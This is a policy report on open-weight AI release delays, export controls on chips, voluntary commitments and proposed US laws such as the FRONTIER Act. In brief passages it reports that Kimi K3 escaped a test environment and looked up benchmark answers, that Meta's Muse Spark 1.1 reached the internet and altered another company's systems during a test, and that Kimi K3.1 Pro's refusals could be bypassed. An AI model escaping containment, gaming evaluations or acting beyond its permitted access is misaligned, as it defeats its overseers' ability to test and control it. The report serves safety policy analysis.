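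That gap could widen, mainly because AI chips need a special kind of fast memory and export controls limit how much of it Huawei can get. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Huawei will have one-eleventh as much usable memory as Nvidia, and that Nvidia will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output of computing power. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of memory would raise that to only about 11%. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

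The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 25-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output. Both sources support the view that Huawei can't close the gap soon, but the Council's claim looks overstated.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Capacity would therefore less than double in over a year, well below the world average growth rate.

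Even so, Chinese laboratories can do serious work on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. According to Hart, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia.

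The main drawback of Chinese chips is that training on them costs more. Epoch AI describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Developers can still train on Chinese chips when they have to, so even perfectly enforced controls could add only a limited delay. The possible delay will shrink if Huawei's production grows faster than Epoch AI expects.

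### Efficiency, lost sales and third countries

Some critics argue that Chinese laboratories learn to use chips better when chips are scarce. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain fits this argument, but laboratories with plenty of chips also have reason to save on them. According to Stanford HAI, for example, careful selection of training data allowed the American model OLMo 3.1 Think to match Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

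American companies can also copy what Moonshot publishes, including its technical report and some of its training software. A gain that everyone shares leaves k unchanged but raises g, so it still weakens the controls. With k at 7, doubling g from 10 to 20 would cut the delay from about 10 months to 8.

Chip companies lose sales under export controls, which is one reason Nvidia has opposed wide controls. The lost sales also give Huawei customers and a reason to improve its software. The Council on Foreign Relations replies that China's demand for computing power is growing faster than Huawei can meet it, so American chips would add to China's total supply. This argument is convincing for the next few years if the memory projections are right. It would be less convincing if Chinese buyers kept refusing American chips, because the United States would then gain neither revenue nor influence.

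Other countries also bear some of the burden. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips for a data centre now needs an American licence, while an American company building nearby is exempt. The Business Times reported that by late November, data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Some of that fall may have had other causes, but cheaper computing would benefit everyone else who rents it.

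Malaysia's government said it welcomes investment in data centres but won't let others use the country to get around export controls. Malaysia and Singapore have both investigated possible diversion of chips. American officials can't inspect data centres in either country without its government's cooperation, and heavy-handed rules could make that cooperation harder to get.

### Effects on open and closed models

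Chip controls slow the training of a Chinese model whether or not its developer publishes the weights. In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei counts this as a strength. His main fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, and limits on chips are the most direct way to prevent that. These limits also help indirectly against misuse of open weights by hampering labs that American law can't reach.

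The controls are poorly suited to a policy concerned only with open weights. They delay closed Chinese models that might never have posed this risk, and they don't delay American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo. They also can't recall weights already published, and modifying a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one.

A shortage of computing power could even make Chinese companies more willing to release their weights, because other companies could then serve the customers they lack the capacity to serve. Controls that slow Moonshot's development of a model could therefore shorten its wait before releasing the weights. But Moonshot waited only 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the wait could not get much shorter.

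## Voluntary delays by developers

Developers have waited between eleven days and about a year to release the weights of finished models they intended to publish. These delays differ mainly in what ended them.

| Model | What ended the wait | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own judgement, after it had published three smaller versions | Almost nine months from the announcement |
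| Grok 2 (xAI) | The arrival of newer Grok models | About a year from launch |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A test of what the model could do after malicious training | About three weeks beyond the planned date |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | A date announced in advance | Eleven days from the hosted launch |

### Publishing smaller versions first

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. It feared that people would use the largest version for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Before each later release, OpenAI reviewed how people were using the available versions and what outside researchers had found, rather than following dates fixed in advance.

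In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of text from the largest GPT-2 model at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, but this was weak evidence about the full model because most people had only been able to use the smaller ones.

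By then, anyone could already download roughly the same model. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The public therefore waited about six months for a model of that size instead of nine.

### Waiting for a successor

In February 2025, Elon Musk said that xAI would publish each Grok model's weights once the next version was fully out, probably within a few months for Grok 2. xAI published Grok 2's weights that August, after launching both Grok 3 and Grok 4. Stronger open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were already available, so the release did not shorten the open-weight lag, and an earlier release might not have either.

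The same rule would matter more at a company whose releases determine the lag. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 88 days after it published Kimi K3's weights. If it had held back those weights until then, and nobody else had published an equal model, the lag at publication would have been about six months instead of three.

A pledge like this also needs to define a generation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's general training. If only an entirely new model counted as a successor, the release of Kimi K3's weights would have to wait for Kimi K4, which might not arrive until mid-2027.

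### Waiting for a test result

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in July 2025 but postponed the release for more safety tests. Its staff then simulated what a capable attacker might do with the published weights. They trained the model to be as good as possible at hacking exercises and, with access to web browsing, at biology tasks relevant to weapons.

The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "high" danger threshold in both fields. It was at most slightly better in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and published it on 5 August.

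This kind of test suits open weights because it measures what other people could turn the model into, not just how it behaves as published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusal training have since appeared. OpenAI's test had already accounted for such changes, but it could still have underestimated the danger if someone later found a better way to train the model.

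Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that rises as better open models are released, under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. The rising baseline is the more serious problem. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 5 points higher on a hacking test than the best one before it, and each developer decides that 5 points is not substantial. After six releases, the best open-weight score has risen 30 points, although every developer followed its rule.

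### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Its reason for the gap is unclear, and it did not respond when Krywko asked for comment on its plans.

Moonshot may have spent some of the time on preparation. It published a detailed technical report and three pieces of training software along with the weights (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so companies planning to host the model might also have wanted notice.

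Being the only seller for a time could also be valuable, but Moonshot couldn't take full advantage of the gap because it had paused new subscriptions. For about the last week of the gap, it turned away customers whom other hosts could have served with access to the weights.

AISI and CAISI used the gap for safety work, publishing a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. According to NIST, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task.

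Moonshot published Kimi K3 on schedule, though these results could have supported either publishing or waiting, depending on the standard used. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, which customers could already use. But it scored 32% on the exploit-writing tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, so a developer that refused to advance the abilities of open models would have had a reason to wait.

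Eleven days was also too short for thorough testing. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. In August, after the weights were public, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A longer delay might have revealed this behavior while Moonshot could still act on it.

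Testers also can't learn everything they need to know from a hosted model. They can measure what it does and what it refuses, but they would have to train it further to repeat OpenAI's experiment. A delay before publication would be more useful if the developer gave trusted testers the weights or let them train the model on its servers. Either option would create extra copies or access points to protect, and Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company shared it with researchers.

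### Promises to wait if a model is dangerous

A developer can also promise in advance to delay any model with a certain capability until certain protections are in place. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls such promises if-then commitments.

In the primer's main example, the capability is advising someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer may offer a model that can do this only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

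A closed developer could try to meet these conditions with filters, monitoring and good security, but an open-weight developer can't because it gives up control of the model when it publishes the weights. For an open model, the commitment has to require something that still holds after publication. For example, tests might show that attackers can't restore the dangerous skill at reasonable cost, or defenders might have fixed the flaws that the model can find. If no such condition is met, the commitment requires the developer to keep the model closed.

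The "if" part is also hard to test. Nobody can safely run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to make a weapon with the model's help and a control group would try without it. Developers mostly use simpler tests, such as written questions about biology. A poor score is some reassurance, but a good score doesn't prove that the model could guide a real project. The primer suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections apply when a model seems close to the threshold. The case for a wide buffer is strong for open weights, because other people will keep improving the model after its release.

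Closed developers wrote the first detailed commitments. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar safety frameworks. Several of them, including Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), have released open-weight models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the sixteen.

Meta's 2025 framework was the clearest about publication. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that could uniquely enable such an attack. The 2024 pledge left each company to choose its own thresholds, so Z.ai's signature gives little indication of when the company would hold back a model. Companies can also drop commitments, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

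Moonshot's stated aim is looser: not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot considers the model weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months.

If Moonshot made those three months a fixed rule, its open models would trail closed models in hacking ability by at least that long. AISI's latest estimate of the lag is already four to seven months, so the rule would not have delayed most recent open models. It would matter if open developers began to catch up. But the principle sets no limit on how dangerous an open model can be, because however dangerous closed models became, Moonshot could publish one slightly less dangerous.

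### The first developer to publish

A developer's promise to wait can delay the public only until someone else publishes an equally good model. If developer *i* finishes its model tᵢ months after the first developer does, and then waits wᵢ months, the public gets the capability at:

the smallest value of tᵢ + wᵢ among all the developers

Suppose three developers finish comparable models, the first at month zero, the second at month one and the third at month four. The table shows what happens if some of them promise to wait six months before publishing and the others publish immediately.

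| Who waits six months | When the public gets the capability |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Immediately |
| The first developer | After 1 month |
| The first and second | After 4 months |
| All three | After 6 months |

In this example, the second developer's promise adds three months because the first has also promised to wait. If the first published immediately, the second's wait would achieve nothing. Each company can therefore truthfully say that waiting alone would do little, even if all three would prefer that everyone wait.

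A company's delay achieves more the further the company is ahead of its nearest competitor. OpenAI gained about six months by delaying GPT-2. According to Özcan and colleagues, it would have gained much less by delaying gpt-oss, because DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable safety tests.

Moonshot's lead in late 2026 was somewhere in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on Raschka's index on 3 December. If Moonshot had withheld the weights until then, it would have delayed public access to that level of general ability by at least 29 days. The current leader can therefore still delay access by weeks on its own, and perhaps longer, but a developer in third or fourth place can add almost no delay.

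Voluntary delays are harder to sustain when developers judge a model only by the danger it adds to what is already available. Once one company publishes a dangerous model, this test allows others to publish similar ones, so the least cautious company sets the standard for the rest. A fixed capability threshold would still hold the others back, but they would lose users to the company that published, and the public would get little protection in return.

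### Why a company might wait anyway

A company can earn money by delaying the release of its model's weights, because until then it is the only seller of the model. This is worth most to a company with plenty of servers, and less to Moonshot, which has too few. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Krywko interviewed, expects Moonshot to keep selling subscriptions and API access after other companies begin hosting Kimi K3, so publishing the weights need not end its income from the model.

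Publishing also makes a company better known. Willison reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. If a company waits for months, the developers of such products may choose another model. This gives a small company trying to win users from American rivals a strong reason to publish quickly.

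Concern for its reputation could instead push a company to delay a release. If criminals use a model in a serious attack, its developer will get much of the blame, even if the criminals could have used another one. Özcan and colleagues think that a single major incident could turn the public against open models in general. That would hurt every open-weight developer, so each has some interest in the others being cautious too.

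Waiting also gives a developer time to find its mistakes, whatever its rivals do. Z.ai gave this as its reason for holding GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The Carnegie primer adds that voluntary commitments let companies try tests and thresholds that governments could later require. A law could also solve the problem of one developer publishing before the others, at least among the companies it covers.

### Removing hacking data instead of waiting

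Moonshot tried another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to Maier, Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then used its own test to measure the effect. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin gives the scores of two other open models for comparison.

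| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. If Moonshot's score had risen evenly over the 99 days between the two launches, the removal would have set the model back by about 16 days. This estimate is crude because the last few tasks on a test are usually the hardest, but it suggests that the delay was weeks rather than months.

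It also did little to limit what people could download, because DeepSeek's model scored higher than the one Moonshot published. But it stopped Moonshot from raising the best open score on this test by almost five points.

Removing data has a clear advantage over waiting because its effect continues after publication. Every downloaded copy lacks the extra practice until someone provides it. The main uncertainty is how hard that would be. Moonshot's scores are for the model as published, but an attacker could train it on security tasks, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. The published model already solves four-fifths of the tasks, so it might not need much training to recover the rest.

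It is also unclear how much the removal affects legitimate users. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at this. The model still seems good at general programming. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But it gives no score on that test for the version trained without the removal, so we can't tell whether the removal lowered the score.

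The scores in the table come from Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) independently tested the model's refusals, but not the data removal. It found that the model refused almost all direct requests for help with attacks, but that its refusals could be bypassed. Once they are bypassed, the remaining protection is whatever the model never learned to do, so it is important that outside testers confirm the drop from 90.5% to 81% and check whether it survives further training. Moonshot could give them the unpublished version, under strict security, to compare with the published one.

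## Waiting periods and release reviews required by law

A law could prevent one company from publishing weights while others wait, because every developer it covered would have to wait. The United States has no federal law that requires such a wait for open weights, and few proposals specify how long the wait should be.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered compulsory staged release in a 2024 report on open weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes a rule under which more people would get access as the developer checked for harm. It cites a comment by Anthony Barrett, who wanted developers to offer restricted access first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerged over a "sufficient" time. The comment doesn't specify a length. The essay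 *Thoughts on open source AI* gives a figure of two years, but only in a thought experiment in which the best open model always trails the best closed one by that long.

American officials and legislators have specified much shorter periods for other purposes, including 30 days for the government to examine closed models before release and 45 or 90 days for emergency orders against dangerous models.

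### Which models a rule covers

The easiest thing to measure is the computing power used in training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later training by the same developer. A fixed threshold covers less over time as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third of its level each year, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ about two years later. A developer might get below the threshold sooner by distilling a stronger model. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

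A capability threshold avoids this problem, but someone has to design the test. Tom's Hardware reported that three agencies were to build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify for the review President Trump ordered in June 2026. Secrecy keeps developers from training towards the test, but also makes it harder for them to know in advance whether their model is covered. A test for open weights should also measure what the model could do after other people modify it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

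NTIA warns that a rule built around specific benchmarks can miss serious harms. For example, people make child sexual abuse images with open models far smaller than the ten-billion-parameter minimum for a "dual-use foundation model", so a rule aimed at the most capable models would not address this harm.

### What starts the clock

The starting date of a fixed wait can matter as much as its length. The table applies a hypothetical 90-day legal wait to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November 2026.

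| What starts the 90 days | Earliest publication date | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The end of training | Depends on a date that only Moonshot knows | Outsiders can't check the date, and developers often keep training a model after it first works |
| The hosted launch | 21 January 2027 | A developer that never hosts its model needs another starting point |
| The first closed model with the same general ability | 30 November 2026 | Someone has to decide which models are equal |
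| Submission to a reviewer | Depends on when Moonshot submits it | Developers may submit an unfinished version to start the clock early |

The third option acts most directly on the open-weight lag, because it holds back only open models that are close to the frontier. Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind in general ability, so Amazon could still have published it immediately. This option also gives testers time to learn from the closed model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against holding open models back as a precaution, but it accepts that the risks of models behind the frontier are better understood than those of frontier models. The law would need a different starting point if an open model reached a capability before any closed one.

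### What ends the wait, and who decides

A fixed waiting period is predictable and cheap to administer, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones. A test can allow harmless models to be released early and dangerous ones to be held longer, but the result depends on who does the testing and what happens if they are late.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

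Suppose three developers submit models on the same day, a thorough test takes 20 days, and the government has one team of testers. With a 30-day deadline, the team finishes testing the first model and gets halfway through the second, but all three can be public by day 30. If developers need approval instead, they publish on days 20, 40 and 60. A shortage of testers therefore puts the public at risk under the deadline, but delays developers under the approval rule. A government that wanted to delay open models could do so under the approval rule by hiring too few testers.

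The framework relied on private assessors, who would have to build their capacity from scratch. The institute suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. A rule for open weights could cover more developers, which makes it harder to choose between private assessors and government testers.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tying openness to demonstrated safety. Safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and most models would probably stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a threshold but was useful to science, only verified researchers could download it, under a system like the one UK Biobank uses for sensitive medical data. Others could work with the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. The centre accepts that some future models might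 never qualify for wider release, leaving most of the world without them. Any researcher who can download the weights can also leak them, and a leak ended the restrictions on Meta's LLaMA.

*Thoughts on open source AI* would require a developer to disclose the threats its model creates and wait to publish the model until society had become robust to them. For a model that finds software flaws, this might mean waiting until users had installed the patches. The condition is attractive because it addresses the harm itself. But the developer can't meet it alone, and the wait could last for years if nobody took responsibility for society's defences.

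### When a foreign model arrives first

Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January and the law makes it wait six months before release. On 1 March, a foreign developer not subject to the law publishes an equally capable model. The law has then delayed public access to the capability by at most two months. For the other four months, it keeps the American model unreleased while everyone, including criminals, can use the foreign one.

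Legislators won't know in advance when the foreign model will arrive. If its chance of arriving is the same every month, as in Commey's model, the average delay from a wait of w months is:

m × (1 − e^(−w/m))

Here m is the average number of months until the foreign model arrives.

| Average time until an equal foreign model | Average delay from a six-month wait | Average delay from a twelve-month wait |
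|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 4 months | 3.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months |

Doubling the wait adds very little delay when foreign developers are close behind. A long American waiting period therefore makes sense only if American open models are well ahead or other countries adopt similar rules.

American open models were not ahead in late 2026. When Amazon released Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already downloadable and had better general ability. A six-month wait would have left Ergo about a year behind the closed frontier at publication without delaying anyone's access to that level of general ability. It might still have delayed access to a dangerous skill, if Ergo had one that Kimi lacked.

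A law could end the wait as soon as an equal foreign model appears. In the example, the American developer would then publish on 1 March, and the law would delay it by two months instead of six. Someone would have to decide whether the foreign model equaled the American one in the capability that justified the wait, not just on a general index. The clause would also make the American standard depend on the least cautious foreign developer.

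The rule could also apply to foreign models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes making compliance a condition of access to the American market. A ban on models that failed their assessments could extend to Hugging Face, where many people download weights, and to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy accepts that some people would still get the models, but argues that driving them underground would make them much less attractive to ordinary users.

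This is more plausible for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because most users depend on a company to host them. But a criminal could use a host in another country, and a state agency could run its own copy. The ban would mainly delay casual misusers and law-abiding companies, including defenders who want to run the model privately.

### Monitoring in the United States and duties in Europe

NTIA compared restrictions with two alternatives, monitoring open models and promoting openness, and recommended monitoring. It thought there was too little evidence in 2024 to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts, learn to evaluate models and prepare a more targeted response. Restrictions could slow safety research, push investment and talent to other countries, and leave the risks in place if those countries kept releasing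 open models.

NTIA also saw drawbacks in monitoring, such as the cost to government and the burden on small companies that must supply information. Monitoring also doesn't delay a release until the government acts on the findings. NTIA therefore also recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights become widely available. Making such tests compulsory could create a waiting period, though the report didn't propose one.

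The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers rather than a fixed waiting period. It exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also evaluate and secure the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market, so on paper they reach further than an American rule limited to American developers.

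The duties could still cause a delay if a developer needed more time to complete its evaluations. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but this achieves much less once people have copies of the weights. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that the EU's AI Office have its evaluators develop methods specifically for open models. It fears that the Act could otherwise lead to rigorous scrutiny of closed models and little oversight of similarly capable open ones.

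### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers open weights without using the term. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold hosted access for months would therefore have to publish a new report when it released the weights.

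The bill sets no waiting period for this report, which can come out at the same time as the model, so people could be downloading the weights before outsiders have read the developer's assessment. The largest developers would face more scrutiny before release. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verifier, which a small developer of open models would not have. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

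The Secretary could then suspend the model's release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which the developer could ask for a hearing. If the Secretary then made a formal finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a final order could last another 90 days, for a total of up to 135 days. The Secretary could renew the final order every 90 days with a new finding. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a deliberate violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

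An order's effect on open weights depends mainly on whether it comes before publication. It could cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on the model's outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone independent of the developer who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them.

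The definition of a frontier developer includes any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it might cover a Chinese company that serves American users. Collecting a fine from that company would be difficult, but enforcement could reach an American host that knew about an order and helped distribute the model.

A foreign model could also weaken the case for an order. One kind of catastrophic risk in the bill is "not publicly available" help with building weapons, and a developer might argue that an equally capable foreign model already makes such help available to everyone. The bill partly addresses this argument by excluding information that people can get elsewhere only if the source isn't another foundation model (a general-purpose model like the ones discussed here).

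Six representatives from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-September, the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

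### The 2026 federal review and its exemption

The only federal pre-release review so far is voluntary. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, asks AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly does not authorize licensing or permit requirements.

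On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies the framework for these reviews but didn't publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it exempts open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as being for open models made by American companies, but Chinese open models appear to be outside the framework too. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"; Xinhua, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and MacCarthy also understands it to leave out Chinese open models.

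The review could therefore shorten the open-weight lag. If the government held a closed model for 30 days while its open competitors kept to their schedules, the measured lag would shrink by up to 30 days. The effect would be smaller if the company used that time for tests it would have run anyway, or if the open developers were waiting to distil the closed model.

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Some officials had suggested retaliating for distillation with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and the campaign defended open models in general. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July, accepts that developers can't control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. MacCarthy agrees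 that a ban would be a mistake but thinks the campaign went too far by winning an exemption from safety reviews as well. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests another motive, that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy objects that publishing them would exempt the new version from review, even though Meta could no longer correct every copy if a similar problem appeared.

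The exemption may not last. Xinhua reported that open models could face review later if their abilities improved sharply. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the framework. According to CBS News, the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, so outsiders couldn't easily check its terms.

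The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, arguing that a federal test could be out of date within days, once people had modified the model. It adds that large companies can absorb months of legal work more easily than small ones, and that China would gain if American open models were released more slowly. Testers can modify a model themselves before judging it, which weakens the first argument. The argument about China is stronger, since an American review does little to delay a capability when an equally capable Chinese model is already available.

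MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because the government could respond to a refusal to participate with export controls, which it had already used against Anthropic's models in June. A small developer of open models could do little to resist such pressure if the government extended the review.

### The prior-restraint objection

A rule that forbids publishing until an official agrees is a prior restraint, and American courts treat these with more suspicion than penalties after publication. That suspicion extends to rules on model weights only if publishing weights counts as speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, was among those that raised First Amendment objections in comments to NTIA. The Abundance Institute argued in another comment that weights communicate information to a computer, as compiled software does, and that people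 have a protected interest in publishing them.

The closest precedent is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program. Its author, Daniel Bernstein, objected to needing an arms-export licence to publish it, and a federal district court agreed that the software was a form of speech. Mark and Scher, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), read the appeals court's later ruling as distinguishing between source code, which people can read, and object code, which only instructs a machine. On that reasoning, they expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. They also note that the case isn't binding precedent, so the question remains open.

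Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with good procedural safeguards, even if weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring censors to decide promptly, allow quick access to a court, and prove their case. By that standard, a 30-day review with a right of appeal is legally much safer than a test with no deadline. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to justify an emergency order at a hearing, but courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaces it.

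A fixed six-month wait would give officials little discretion to abuse, because nobody would judge individual models. But a developer would have no way to end the wait early by proving that its model was harmless.

Restricting research papers would be much harder to defend in court than restricting weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research as speech and to allow its suppression only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A law that delayed the weights but let the developer describe its methods would therefore have a better chance of being upheld, but it would also let competitors use those methods to build a substitute during the wait.

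Mark and Scher think an approval system would need a new law from Congress, and they worry that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, which is longer than the 99 days between Moonshot's launches of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What a delay costs, and what companies might get in return

Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a company earned most of its money from a model at a steady rate over six months, a 30-day delay would cost it about a sixth of that income, unless its competitors had to wait too.

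Ball was writing about delays to all access. A law that delayed only the publication of weights could cost developers much less, because they could sell hosted access in the meantime. A company with plenty of servers might even profit from the wait. A small company that relies on others to host its model would lose more, because users might choose a foreign model before the company was allowed to publish its own.

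The government could also offer companies protection from antitrust law in return for following a release schedule. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes that the leading laboratories want this protection so that they can work together against theft and distillation. It proposes giving it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation.

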